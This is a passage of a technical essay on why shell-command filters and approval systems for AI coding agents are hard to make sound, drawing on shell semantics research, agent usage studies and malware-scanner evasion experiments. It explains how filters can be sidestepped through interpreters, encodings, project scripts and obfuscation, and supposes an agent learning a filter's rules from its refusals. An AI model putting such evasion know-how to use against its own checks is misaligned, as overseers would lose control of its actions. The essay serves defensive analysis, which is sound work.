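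The shell expands a command's text into a list of words that depends on both the text and the shell's current state. The program that runs receives this list, but the filter checks the original text. The two can differ in their filenames, the number of arguments and even the command's name, which the shell identifies only during expansion. Some commands do not name a program at all. For example, `> empty.txt` creates an empty file, or empties an existing one.

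A filter could try to compute *X*(*t*, *s*) itself. It can look up variables and list files, but command substitution is harder. According to *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019), the shell opens a channel for the output, starts a copy of itself to run the inner command, reads everything the command prints, and waits for it to finish before continuing expansion. To determine what `$(whoami)` becomes, a filter therefore has to run `whoami` or predict its output. `whoami` is harmless, but the same syntax can contain any command, and a filter that ran the command would do so before deciding whether to allow it.

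Expansion can also change the state it reads. If `n` is 2, `echo $((n+=1))` adds 1 to `n` and prints 3. Running it again prints 4. A filter that expanded the command in ana's own shell would therefore change `n` before the command ran. The filter could expand it in a copy of the shell instead. That would protect `n`, but a command run during expansion could still alter files.

Even a correct expansion may be out of date by the time the command runs. The filter computes *X*(*t*, *s*₀) from the state *s*₀ at the time of the check, and the shell computes *X*(*t*, *s*₁) from a later state *s*₁. The filter has checked the right words only if the two lists are equal. They may differ if another program adds a file between the two expansions, and if a person must approve the command, that interval includes the time they take to answer.

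The state can change without any other program being involved. Under the Open Group's rules, the shell expands each command in a chain only when it is about to run it. Take this line, in which `touch` creates an empty file:

```
touch ch3.txt && head -n 3 ch*.txt
```

If the filter lists the matching files before the line runs, it finds `ch1.txt` and `ch2.txt`. By the time the shell expands the pattern, `ch3.txt` exists too, so `head` receives three names. Reusing an earlier approval has the same problem. The first time ana runs `head -n 3 *.txt > preview.txt`, the shell expands the pattern before it creates `preview.txt`. The second time, `preview.txt` already exists, so `head` receives it as an argument too.

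The standard closes this gap only when the option against overwriting files is on. The shell must then check whether a file exists and create it in one indivisible operation, so no other program can create the file in between. A command filter cannot combine its check with the action because it finishes before the shell starts.

Many commands are much simpler than ana's. `git status` contains no variables, patterns or quotes, so expansion leaves its words unchanged, and only aliases, name lookup and the current folder can affect which program runs and where. Even for short commands, the filter must split the text as the shell does. If it splits at every space, it will read `"ana notes.txt"` as two filenames. Several agent products have had vulnerabilities because their filters mishandled one of the steps above.

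### A precise definition of the shell

Greenberg and Blatt turned the standard's prose into a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each construct does. Their semantics, Smoosh, is also a working shell. Given a state and a partly executed command, its rules determine the next state and what remains of the command. The state includes variables, functions, aliases, options, the current directory, signal handlers and the result of the last command.

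The two functions at the core of Smoosh are 1,034 lines long. Greenberg and Blatt call "simple commands" the most complex part of command evaluation. This is the standard's term for commands without loops or conditions, such as ana's. The standard uses a twelve-point outline to explain how such a command assigns variables and an eleven-point outline to explain how the shell finds the program.

On three collections of tests, Smoosh followed the POSIX standard more closely than seven other shells, including bash and zsh. Work on Smoosh also uncovered bugs in four of those shells, in the standard and in its official test suite. A filter's author therefore cannot assume that a shell behaves exactly as the standard requires.

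The standard also leaves some behavior open. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 relevant uses of "unspecified" and 17 of "undefined", and Smoosh implements one behavior where the standard allows several. Shells also add their own features. According to *Shell Expansions* in GNU's bash manual, bash performs brace expansion before all the standard expansions, so `echo {a,b}.txt` prints `a.txt b.txt` in bash but `{a,b}.txt` in dash, a smaller shell. Zsh does not split unquoted variables by default, so ana's `$drafts` would remain one word and `head` would look for a single file with a space in its name. Classifying a command therefore requires knowing which shell will run it as well as the state of the machine.

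Smoosh can run with real or simulated system calls. The simulated mode shows a script's expansions step by step without affecting the machine. A checker can therefore use the shell's own rules, but those rules don't determine what `head` or any other external program will do after the shell starts it.

### Why aliases make parsing difficult

Most programming languages let a tool parse a whole file before any of it runs. In a shell, each complete command runs before the shell tokenizes the next one. Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen, in *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts*, identify this mixing of reading and running as one of the difficulties in parsing scripts statically. Aliases show why it matters:

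```
if [ -e ch1.txt ]; then alias each='for'; fi
each f in ch1.txt ch2.txt; do echo "$f"; done
```

If `ch1.txt` exists, the first line makes `each` an alias for `for`, the word that begins a loop. A shell that expands aliases then parses the second line as a loop that prints two names. If the file does not exist, the second line is a syntax error. A parser with only the text cannot determine which case applies. Access to the file system would not solve the problem in general, because any program could replace the file test. Deciding whether the shell will ever parse the second line as a loop is then as hard as the halting problem.

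Even the grammar of a shell script can therefore be a semantic property, though real scripts seldom cause this much trouble. In a later collection of 28,814 scripts, 99.9 percent followed the standard's syntax, and Morbig, a static parser that all three of that paper's authors helped develop, parsed all of those.

### Debian's installation scripts

Those scripts come from Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Many Debian packages include shell scripts that run with full administrator rights when someone installs, upgrades or removes the package. A mistake can damage files that belong to other software, so researchers have long tried to predict what the scripts will do.

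*Solving package dependencies* (2008) describes an early attempt to find packages that overwrite each other's files. Of about 200 million possible pairs, 867 shared a file according to Debian's index. To find out whether one package moved the other's file out of the way first, the researchers would have had to analyze its installation script. They considered an exact analysis impossible, because a script's effect depends on the state of the system and the shell is a full programming language. After further checks left 102 pairs, they ran the scripts instead by installing each pair in an isolated directory, which took 2.5 hours in total.

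The CoLiS project later analyzed the scripts without running them, as *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages* (Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2020) describes. The researchers first parsed each script with Morbig and translated it into a small language with precise rules. They then used symbolic execution, which follows a program with unknowns in place of some values and records the conditions under which each outcome occurs. Here the unknown is the file system. They described each command by formulas that relate the files before it to the files after it, with separate formulas for success and failure. For one package, the analysis showed that a script that removes a configuration file will fail if there is a folder at that location.

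The analysis covered 28,814 scripts in 12,592 packages and took about half an hour on a 40-processor machine. The translator accepted 77 percent of the scripts and rejected the rest, mainly because they used filename patterns, complex variable expansions or advanced redirections. The tool then tried nine scenarios for each package, such as a first installation or a removal. It completed 40 percent of the 113,328 scenarios and part of another 12 percent.

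External programs caused more failures than the shell language did. Untranslated scripts accounted for 28 percent of the failures, and commands or options the tool had no description for accounted for 71 percent. A filter that used this tool and failed closed would have to block the command or ask for approval in most cases. That share could be lower for an agent, whose typical command is much shorter than an installation script.

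The scripts were much simpler than the shell allows. Only 3,008 contained a variable whose value changed, and none contained a recursive function (one that calls itself). About 2,300 had a `while` loop, and 93 percent of those loops just read through a list of a package's files. Theoretical worst cases are therefore rare in this collection, as they were among Pérez-Acle's random programs.

Becker and colleagues reported 152 bugs to Debian between 2016 and 2019. Simple text analysis found 95 of them, and symbolic execution found 5. Text analysis did well because the rules it checked were about text, such as whether a script turns on the option that makes it stop at the first error. The 5 bugs found by symbolic execution were errors in what the scripts would do.

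The analysis can also miss bugs because it leaves out file permissions and assumes that no other program is changing the system at the same time. That assumption does not hold for a filter on a busy machine, where another program may change the system after the filter checks a command and before the command runs.

### Analyzers from 2025 and 2026

*Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization*, by Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues, deals with the dependence on state by moving the analysis to run time. It describes a system that runs parts of scripts in parallel to speed them up. Variables and command substitutions make a script hard to analyze in advance, so the system alternates between analyzing the script and running it, which lets it use the actual state at each point instead of guessing.

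That doesn't help someone who wants a warning before anything runs. In *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked whether shell users could have the advance analysis that most other major languages offer. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues presented an analyzer of this kind, SaSh, in 2026.

SaSh also uses symbolic execution, but it allows variables as well as files to be unknown. For each unknown word, it records a fixed beginning, a fixed ending and the number of pieces into which the word may split, rather than listing every possible expansion. In `head $1/notes.txt`, where the user supplies `$1`, the file argument becomes "anything that ends in `/notes.txt`, in one or more pieces". If the argument were quoted, it would be exactly one piece. This is an abstract description, like the number ranges in the previous section, designed for the mistakes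 people make with spaces and empty variables.

Lazarek and colleagues tested SaSh on 61 real scripts with 116 documented bugs, including the Steam updater. It found 115 of the bugs within a minute and gave no false warnings about the fixed versions. In the case it missed, the script deleted a folder that the user had named, which is often what the user wants. ShellCheck, a popular tool that looks for suspicious patterns in a script's text, gave a relevant warning for 42 of the 116 bugs. For 7 of those 42, it still gave the same warning after the bug was fixed.

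The researchers then rewrote the scripts containing those 42 bugs, changing the text but not the behavior. SaSh still found all 42, and ShellCheck found none. This shows that deliberate rewriting can evade ShellCheck's patterns, but it doesn't measure how often ShellCheck misses bugs in ordinary scripts, because the researchers made the changes to show that the patterns are brittle. Command filters have a similar weakness when an adversary chooses the wording.

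SaSh's result of 115 out of 116 probably overstates how well it works too, because the researchers derived its bug categories from the same scripts. Better evidence is that SaSh found 70 previously unknown bugs in 44 open-source projects that they had not used to design it. The projects had accepted 27 fixes by the time of writing.

SaSh and CoLiS restrict the problem in different ways:

| | CoLiS | SaSh |
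|---|---|---|
| Intended scripts | Debian installation scripts | standard shell scripts in general |
| Variables | values known | may be unknown |
| Filename patterns | rejects the script | treats the result as unknown |
| Loops | up to a set number of passes | three passes by default, or all if the list is known |
| Programs without a description | cannot complete that path | assumes they have no effect |
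| Parallel activity | assumes none | treats background commands as if they ran in sequence |

SaSh analyzes `eval`, which runs a string as shell code, only if it can determine the exact string. It ignores `trap`, which sets commands to run when a signal arrives, because a signal can arrive at any moment.

These choices suit a tool for finding bugs. Almost any script could do damage in some strange environment, so a tool that reported every possibility would produce too many warnings to be useful. SaSh therefore assumes favorable conditions and reports the problems that remain. A sound filter would have to assume unfavorable conditions, since a forbidden effect that happens only in a strange environment is still forbidden. It would also have to block any program it had no description for, whereas SaSh assumes that such a program does nothing.

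Speed could also limit such a filter. SaSh analyzed 77 of 119 correct scripts from a standard collection within a second and 110 within a minute, but 3 were still unfinished after an hour. The short commands that agents usually write should take less time, provided the analyzer has descriptions of the programs they call. Someone has to write each description by hand, and SaSh so far has them for only a small set of common commands.

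## Commands that start or carry other programs

Some programs cannot have the kind of description that SaSh relies on, because what they do depends on code they receive as an argument, through their input or from a file. Even a filter that reproduces every expansion the shell performs can still fail to determine what such a command will do.

### Interpreters and Turing completeness

An interpreter is a program that runs code it receives as text. The shell is one, and so are `python3`, which runs Python, and `node`, which runs JavaScript. Many interpreters accept code directly on the command line:

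```
python3 -c 'import os; os.mkdir("reports")'
```

The shell passes the quoted text to Python unchanged. Python makes a system call to create the folder `reports` without starting `mkdir`, so a deny pattern for `mkdir reports` doesn't match. The filter's author could add a pattern for this line, but would need more patterns for every language on the machine and every way of writing the code. A Python parser would recover the code's structure, but Rice's theorem would still apply to what the code does.

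Python is Turing complete, so given unlimited memory, it can express any computation that any other programming language can. Variables that can hold numbers of any size, a way to test them, and a loop are enough to make a language Turing complete. A filter that blocks a hundred other languages and tools but allows any Python code does not reduce what the agent can compute, because Python can perform every computation they could.

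Turing completeness describes what a language can calculate, not whether it can access files or networks. The Unix standard includes a calculator called `bc`, which has variables and loops, so predicting whether a `bc` program will ever print a result is as hard as the halting problem. For example, a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture fits in a few lines of `bc`. But standard `bc` has no instruction for creating a folder or opening a network connection, so it is unlikely to violate a policy that forbids only those acts.

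Python can carry out any computation and can use nearly everything the operating system offers. If a denylist lets every Python program run, and Python can request anything the user's account may do, then an agent can produce the same effects as it could with no denylist. The denylist still blocks commands whose text matches it, including inline Python that contains a forbidden word, but each blocked command has a permitted equivalent.

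The denylist can still catch accidents, but Gregory found no good way to measure how much more often an agent writes a command in its conventional form than in a contrived one (*Allowlisting Some Bash Commands is Often the Same as Allowlisting All*).

Many users allow interpreters anyway. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43 percent allowed interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers "essentially equivalent in practice". Auto mode sets such rules aside so that its LLM judge checks the commands. That requires a list of interpreters, and Anthropic concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

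### Utilities that start other programs

The list is hard to complete because many programs that nobody would call interpreters can also hand over control. Take `find`, which searches folders for files:

```
find . -name '*.txt' -exec wc -l {} +
```

The command `find . -name '*.txt' -exec wc -l {} +` finds every text file in the current folder and its subfolders, then starts the program `wc` to count their lines. The `-exec` option accepts the name of any program, so permission to search files can become permission to run anything. According to Anthropic's manual, Claude Code asks the user before running such a command, even if the user has a general allow rule for `find`.

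Some text editors and file viewers can open a shell, and some text-processing utilities contain a complete programming language. Chen and Lin found that one product's built-in list of interpreters omitted a standard utility that has both features. The problem predates AI agents. The program `sudo` lets an administrator allow particular users to run particular commands with higher privileges, and its manual has long warned about programs that start others. *Sudo in Linux* (Steve T, 2008), a post to the project's mailing list, quotes the warning that a program, once started, "is free to do whatever it pleases".

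A filter's author would have to check every utility for such features. In the 11,255 recorded runs behind *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), a project that generates training tasks for agents, the agents used more than 720 different Linux commands. Most are probably harmless in this respect, but confirming this means reading each command's documentation, including rarely used options, and checking again when a new version adds more.

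### Text that a program decodes or computes

An encoding is a rule for writing one text as another. Base64, for example, represents any data with letters, digits and a few symbols, so that it survives systems built for plain text. This command decodes a short piece of it:

```
echo aGVsbG8K | base64 -d
```

The command prints `hello`, a word that doesn't appear in the command itself. Here the decoded text is only printed, but an interpreter that received such text as code would run it. A pattern that searches the original command for the decoded text would not find it.

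The natural remedy is to decode the command before matching it. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a filter that does this with nine kinds of rewriting. For example, it replaces variables with values assigned earlier in the same command, turns numeric character codes back into letters, and joins words that quotation marks have split. The filter then applies its rules to the original command and every rewritten version, and returns the most severe verdict. An extra rewrite can therefore expose a danger or add a false positive, but it can't hide a danger found in another version.

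Decoding helps when the filter covers the encoding. About 95 of the 630 commands in Yang's larger test set were obfuscated (disguised without changing what they do). On that set, turning off AgentTrust's rewrites raised the share of dangerous commands it let through from 6.4 to 15.7 percent. Turning them off made no difference on the smaller set of 300, which contained few obfuscated commands. Four of the nine wrong verdicts that Yang examined on the smaller set involved nested encodings, where the filter had removed only the outer layer.

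A filter could handle nested layers of encodings it already covers by repeating its rewrites until the text stopped changing. But a program can use its own encoding. It might store each letter as the one before it in the alphabet, so that `gdkkn` stands for `hello`, or calculate the letters. Any program that prints `hello` is in effect an encoding of `hello`, so there are as many encodings as there are programs.

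No decoder can always work out what a program will print, because a program can run an arbitrary computation before it prints `hello`, and no general method can decide whether that computation will halt.

AgentTrust rewrites commands using only their text, to avoid running unchecked code. It resolves command substitutions only in a few simple cases, such as one that prints a fixed string. Yang also decided against a full shell parser for now, partly because a parser would make it tempting to evaluate substitutions for better coverage.

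A filter can avoid the decoding problem by refusing any command that passes computed text to an interpreter, whatever the text is. This blocks some harmless commands, and it works only if the filter recognizes every program that can act as an interpreter, which brings back the difficulty with lists.

### A fixed command and a changing file

Code can also wait in a file, as it does with `npm test`. Web developers commonly build a project with `npm run build`. The program `npm` looks in the project's configuration file, `package.json`, for an entry called `build`. Suppose the file contains this:

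```
{ "scripts": { "build": "echo 'Nothing to build yet'" } }
```

The command prints a sentence and changes nothing. Now someone edits the file:

```
{ "scripts": { "build": "mkdir reports" } }
```

The same command now creates a folder. In both cases, `npm` passes the text of the entry to a new shell, which tokenizes and expands it as usual. The command filter checked only the line `npm run build`, not the text passed to the new shell.

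A filter could also open `package.json` and check the entry. But in real projects the entry often starts a program that reads more files, some of them in packages that other people wrote. The filter would have to follow the whole chain, and its result would be reliable only if nobody changed any of those files between the check and the run.

*Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses `npm run build` to prove a limit on approval systems. The project's script works locally in one version and fetches something from the network in the other. If a policy permits only the local version, an approval system that receives identical information about both cannot guarantee the right decision in both cases. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a system that approves with probability *p* wrongly approves the forbidden version with probability *p* and wrongly blocks the permitted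 one with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

The researchers then compared 111 approval records with what happened when the approved commands ran. They sorted effects into six broad kinds, such as changing files and using the network. Judged only by their explicit contents, 40 of the 111 records omitted at least one kind of effect that occurred. The number fell to 17 with general knowledge of what each command does, and to 13 with project files and settings that were available before the decision. The figure of 13 probably understates the remaining uncertainty, because a record can correctly list "changes files" without identifying which files.

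Using that context in advance can mean more approval requests. For 17 further workflows, Zhang and colleagues predicted the kinds of effect before anything ran, and adding the predictions to the approval records reduced the number of missing effects from 10 to 3. But their policy required another approval in 17 of 18 cases, including 9 where general knowledge of the command had already covered every effect. In a later replay, a narrower rule reduced the requests to 7 of 18, but it produced no request in 2 of the 7 cases where such knowledge had missed an effect. Users who already accept nearly every prompt are unlikely to read the additional ones carefully.

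When the agent writes a script and runs it later, a filter that keeps a record of earlier steps can also check the script's contents. Anthropic instructs its judge to do this. In the design Anthropic published in March, the judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not their results. Its input therefore includes a script the agent has just written, but not one that was already in the project.

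Whether a command is safe can depend on a file's contents even when no program runs them as code. Yang's example is a command that uploads whatever data it receives to a web address. The upload is harmless if the data comes from a public document but a serious leak if it comes from a file of passwords. Yang labeled the command as needing review, but AgentTrust's rules rated it low risk and allowed it. A rule could check the file's name, which helps with names that usually indicate secrets, but `notes.txt` may hold a shopping list or a password. Yang leaves such cases to an LLM judge, which can do no better than the rules unless it also receives information about the data.

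### What forbidding these commands would cost

Software development consists largely of running commands that execute code from elsewhere, so blocking all of them would stop much of the work. Tests are themselves programs, so a test runner has to execute whatever the test files contain. Build tools, code generators and package scripts also run project code. Some linters, which look for mistakes in source code, run code from their configuration files. Gregory concludes that permission to edit a project's files and run one of these tools often amounts to permission to run anything.

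An agent can sometimes cause code to run without issuing a command. Many web developers leave a program running that rebuilds the site whenever a file changes. If an agent saves a file in such a project, the new code may run immediately, and a command filter has nothing to check because the agent used only its file-editing tool.

Environment runners, another common case, start a command in an environment with the right versions of a project's tools. For example, `devbox run npm test` runs the project's tests in an environment managed by Devbox. A rule that allows `devbox run` followed by anything permits any command. Anthropic advises users to write rules that also name the inner command, such as `devbox run npm test`. Such a rule doesn't allow other inner commands, but `npm test` still runs whatever the project file specifies.

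Agents often use interpreters. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) reports 153,496 uses of commands that act on the machine rather than just inspect it. About 21 percent ran Python, and another 4 percent ran JavaScript or shell scripts. In *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), a model built whole Python projects from written specifications. It used inline Python in 88.2 percent of the collected runs and ran the test suite in 33.2 percent. Those runs come from Python projects and exclude unsuccessful attempts, so the figure for Python is probably higher than in other kinds of work.

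A parser that handles only shell syntax also treats embedded code as data and misses the logic inside it. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) covers agents doing office work on two benchmarks. On one of them, APEX-Agents, the shell commands contained long embedded programs, and removing embedded and quoted text from the commands also removed most signs of loops and conditions.

Frequent use doesn't prove that agents need interpreters. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, found that the way an agent edits files depends on both its model and its harness. They compared a generic harness, in which agents work mainly through the shell, with each company's own product:

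| Model | Harness | Edits with the harness's own editing tool | Edits with inline Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | generic | 0.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 30.9% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | generic | 37.0% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 92.4% | 0.2% |

The percentages are approximate because a rule-based program classified the edits. Still, Claude Opus 4.7 hardly used Python for editing in either harness, so blocking inline Python would interfere much less with its edits than with GPT-5.5's. A dedicated editing tool also lets the filter check a file name and the new text instead of a program that makes the change.

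*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how a ban on running code affects bug fixing. The researchers counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task in public records of earlier agents. They then gave three agents 200 real bugs to fix, with different limits on running code. When they told Claude Code and Codex not to run tests or project scripts, and left out the packages those scripts needed, the share of bugs fixed fell by only 1.25 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Claude Code also used less than half as much text.

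Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to how the agents worked. In more than half of the cases, Claude Code and Codex made a single edit whether or not they could run code. Most fixes that failed the official evaluation had passed the tests the agents chose themselves. A team might therefore be able to forbid test runs for small repairs with little loss. The experiment provides weaker evidence about building a whole project, where many parts have to work together. It also did not test a ban on interpreters, since a basic Python interpreter remained available throughout.

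## Experiments with malware scanners

An antivirus scanner, like a command filter, inspects code to decide whether it may run. The scanner checks program files to stop malware, which is software written to do harm. Researchers have tested commercial scanners with rewritten versions of known malware since at least 2003, so scanners have a much longer experimental record than coding agents' filters.

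### Signatures and viruses that change form

A classic malware scanner searches files for a signature, a sequence of bytes that occurs in one virus and rarely in other files. Christodorescu and Jha (2003), in *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns*, give the example of Chernobyl, a virus from the late 1990s that overwrites hard disks. Versions 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 differ mainly in the date they do their damage, so one signature matches all three. A signature works like a deny pattern for programs, and it is effective as long as new copies contain the same byte sequence as the copy analysts studied.

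Virus writers therefore made the copies look different. A polymorphic virus encrypts its body with a new key each time it spreads. Only a short decryption routine stays unencrypted, and the virus rewrites that routine too. A metamorphic virus rewrites all of its code in each copy. It may reorder instructions, replace some with equivalents, or interleave its code with that of the program it infects.

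Scanner makers could counter some of this. They turned fixed signatures into regular expressions that could skip over filler instructions. They also ran suspicious programs for a while in an emulator, a simulated computer. A polymorphic virus has to decrypt itself before it can act, so its original body, including the signature, eventually appears in the simulated memory.

### Tests on altered viruses, 2003 and 2004

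In 2003, Christodorescu and Jha took four viruses, including Chernobyl, that three commercial scanners all detected. They altered each virus by inserting instructions that do nothing and by rearranging its code, with jumps added to preserve the order of execution. No scanner detected any of the altered viruses. Inserting the do-nothing instructions alone was enough to make one scanner miss Chernobyl, even though regular expressions can handle that change and the virus had peaked five years earlier.

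The researchers altered the viruses to defeat the scanners, and the scanners missed them in all twelve tests. The experiment shows that simple changes were enough, but not how often altered viruses got past scanners in ordinary use.

Their next experiment measured rates. Christodorescu and Jha (2004), in *Testing Malware Detectors*, used eight viruses and worms written in Visual Basic, whose programs can spread as readable text, much like shell scripts. They applied four kinds of change with randomly chosen settings:

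- renaming variables
- inserting code that has no effect
- reordering code
- encoding part of the program as data that it decodes when it runs

This produced between 31 and 5,592 variants of each program. The researchers also worked out which lines of the original each scanner relied on. For four of the programs, the table gives the share of variants that each scanner missed. The figure in brackets is the share of the program's text that the scanner's signature covered.

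| Program | Norton | Sophos | McAfee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Kournikova | 12% (3%) | 12% (41%) | 75% (100%) |
| Melissa | 87% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 5% (23%) |
| Lucky2 | 85% (6%) | 100% (100%) | 53% (22%) |
| Yovp | 56% (7%) | 100% (100%) | 38% (20%) |

When a scanner used the whole program as its signature, it missed at least 75 percent of the variants. Such a signature will almost never match a harmless file, but nearly any change to the program prevents a match. Shorter signatures usually did better, but not always. Norton's signature for Lucky2 covered only 6 percent of the text and still missed 85 percent of the variants, so it also matters which lines a signature covers. The authors warn against using the figures to rank the three products.

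The kind of change also mattered. Renaming variables caused few problems, and McAfee's scanner caught almost every renamed variant. Reordering and encoding defeated the scanners far more often, and at about the same rate. This is odd because reordering is much easier to undo. Anyone can do it by following the jumps, whereas encoding hides the text until the program runs. Christodorescu and Jha concluded that the scanners wrongly assumed that instructions run in the order they are written. Some signatures were even case-sensitive, although Visual Basic ignores case in its keywords. A command filter that splits text at every space makes a similar mistake, because it relies on a rule that the shell language doesn't have.

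The experiment also produced an accidental false positive. When one of the authors saved a draft of the paper that contained a table of the signatures, antivirus software flagged the document as infected and quarantined it. The document only quoted the malware, just as `echo "end.txt is finished"` only mentions a file.

The certification tests of the time would not have revealed any of this. Testing laboratories required a scanner to detect every virus on a list of those in circulation, and at least 90 percent of those known only from collections. They used unmodified viruses, so a product could score 100 percent on the list and still miss most variants of a virus on it. A benchmark of fixed commands would likewise not show whether a command filter catches variants of those commands.

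An adversary who can query a scanner repeatedly can also use its answers to learn what the scanner detects. In the slides for their talk on the paper, Christodorescu and Jha warned that a virus could learn the signature by repeatedly trying to enter a system. An agent could similarly learn what a command filter blocks from each refusal.

### Matching behavior instead of bytes

If the bytes can change while the behavior stays the same, a detector should look for the behavior. The 2003 paper included a first attempt at this, a tool called SAFE. It maps the paths that execution can take through a program, ignores do-nothing instructions and superfluous jumps, and uses patterns with placeholders, so renaming makes no difference. SAFE recognized all ten versions of each of the four viruses and raised no alarm on four harmless programs. But it took 16 minutes to check a media player of about one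 megabyte, not counting the time to recover the instructions from the file. The tests also covered only the kinds of change its designers had in mind.

Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues took the idea further in *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* (2005), partly for a practical reason. The slides for their talk cited the antivirus company Symantec, which counted 445 new viruses and worms in the first half of 2002 and 7,360 in the second half of 2004. Many were small variations on earlier ones, and each variation could require a new signature.

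The detector uses templates, which are short programs with placeholders for storage locations and constants. One of the two templates in the experiments describes a program that unpacks itself. A loop reads data from one area of memory, transforms it and writes it to another, and execution then jumps to the second area. The template doesn't specify which areas these are or how the loop transforms the data.

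The paper defines exactly when a program contains the behavior in a template. If the template and a part of the program start with the same memory contents, they must leave the same values in every memory location that the template changes. The program must also make all the template's requests to the operating system, in the same order, though it may make others in between. A further condition covers jumps into memory that the template has changed. This definition is a form of semantic equivalence that ignores whatever else the program does.

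Christodorescu and colleagues proved, by a reduction from the halting problem, that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets this definition. Their detector therefore returns only "yes" or "don't know". It pairs each instruction in the template with one in the program, then tries to prove that values pass unchanged between the paired instructions. If it succeeds for the whole template, it returns "yes", and the program does contain the behavior.

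The "don't know" cases include some simple programs. Suppose the template sets ten items in a list to zero, from first to last. A program that zeroes every other item and then the rest has the same effect, but the detector doesn't recognize it because it only matches programs that change memory in the template's order. The detector can handle reordered code, renamed storage and inserted code that has no effect. It handles replaced instructions only to a limited extent, and it cannot recognize a different method of getting the same result.

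The researchers tried the two templates on 21 email worms, seven each from the families Netsky, Beagle and Sober. The unpacking template matched all 21. The mass-emailing template matched every Netsky and Beagle worm but none of the Sober worms. The detector flagged no harmless programs. One template could thus detect worms that would otherwise require many signatures, though the detector took between one and two minutes per worm on average. Unpacking isn't harmful in itself, so the unpacking template detects a habit of malware writers rather than the damage their programs do.

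### Which changes a detector provably withstands

A test on variants shows that a detector withstood those variants. In 2007 Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues, in *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection*, asked for more, namely a proof that a detector withstands every variant that a given kind of change can produce. They call a detector "complete" for a kind of change if it never misses malware altered in that way. This corresponds to a sound filter in the sense used here. (They use "sound" for the opposite virtue, the absence of false positives.)

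The framework describes a program by its traces. Each trace is the sequence of states the machine passes through in a run. The framework keeps only the trace's effects on variables and memory and drops the instructions that caused them. A program contains the malware if some part of the program produces the malware's effects.

To detect altered malware, a detector has to ignore whatever the alteration changes. Dalla Preda and colleagues express this as an abstraction, a rule for discarding detail. If the abstraction gives the same result for every program before and after a certain kind of change, a detector that compares these results never misses malware altered in that way. An abstraction that discards everything also meets this condition, but a detector using it flags every program as infected by every virus. The difficulty is finding an abstraction that discards exactly what the alteration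 affects.

Reordering malware with jumps or inserting instructions without effect leaves the original sequence of effects intact, possibly with other effects in between. A detector that looks for the original sequence inside the longer one catches all variants made by these changes, alone or combined, and gives no false alarms. Renaming variables changes the names in the trace, so the detector canonicalizes them before comparing. In both the malware and the program, it gives the name V1 to the first variable that receives a value, V2 to the next, and so on.

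Applied to the detector of 2005, the framework gave a mixed verdict:

| Kind of change | Does the detector provably catch every variant? |
|---|---|
| reordering code | yes |
| inserting code without effect | yes |
| renaming variables | yes |
| replacing instructions with equivalents | no |

Each "yes" depends on Dalla Preda and colleagues' assumption that the detector's two helper analyses are perfect. One recovers the map of possible execution paths from the program file, and the other decides whether a stretch of code leaves a value unchanged. No real analysis can do the second task perfectly for all programs, since it amounts to deciding equivalence, which Cohen had shown to be undecidable. The proofs thus narrow the question to how well the helpers work when somebody tries to confuse them.

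### Opaque constants

Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, attacked the helpers. Their method uses opaque constants. An opaque constant is a value that a program calculates in a roundabout way, so that it always comes out the same but an analyzer can't easily tell what it will be. This command is a mild example:

```
echo $((n*(n+1)%2))
```

The command prints the remainder after dividing *n* × (*n* + 1) by 2. One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so the product is even and the command prints 0 for every whole number *n*. An analysis that tracks only ranges can't establish this. One that tracks whether numbers are odd or even also fails if it has no information about *n*, unless it considers the odd and even cases separately.

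A designer can program an analyzer to handle this arithmetic, so Moser and colleagues looked for a calculation that can't be handled that way. They used satisfiability, the problem in Spinellis's virus. Their program contains a logical formula that no combination of true and false values can satisfy. At run time it picks values at random and evaluates the formula. The result is always "false", but an analyzer can only establish this by proving that the formula has no solution, and no known method does that quickly for every formula.

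Hiding constants greatly hinders analysis because programs use them everywhere. A constant may determine where execution continues, where data is stored or which operating system function is called. If an analyzer can't determine these values, it can't map the execution paths or tell whether two instructions use the same data.

The researchers altered three well-known email worms in this way and checked that the worms still worked. They then ran four commercial scanners that had recognized all the originals. Two scanners missed all three altered worms, and the other two missed one each. Those two caught the remaining worms because their signatures covered stored data, which the alteration had not changed. A more advanced research detector, which looks for programs that copy their own file to another place, missed all three. Simpler opaque constants were enough to defeat the tools of the time,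 so the calculations based on satisfiability weren't needed.

Moser and colleagues did not run the semantics-aware detector of 2005, but they argued plausibly that it would fail because it depends on the same recovery of execution paths and on recognizing equal constants. Dalla Preda and colleagues assumed that the helpers for these tasks were perfect.

The disguise had drawbacks, but they were small enough for a malware author to accept. Of 774 ordinary Linux programs that the researchers altered in the same way, 11 crashed. With the simpler constants, the programs' code more than tripled in size on average, and demanding programs took about 50 percent longer to run.

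The hardness result applies only to analyzers that must find the exact value for every formula. An analyzer can instead over-approximate by following both possibilities, but it then finds that the program might do almost anything, and a scanner that flagged every such program would raise many false alarms. Moser and colleagues considered flagging programs just for being disguised and saw the same problem, because companies also disguise legitimate software to protect their intellectual property.

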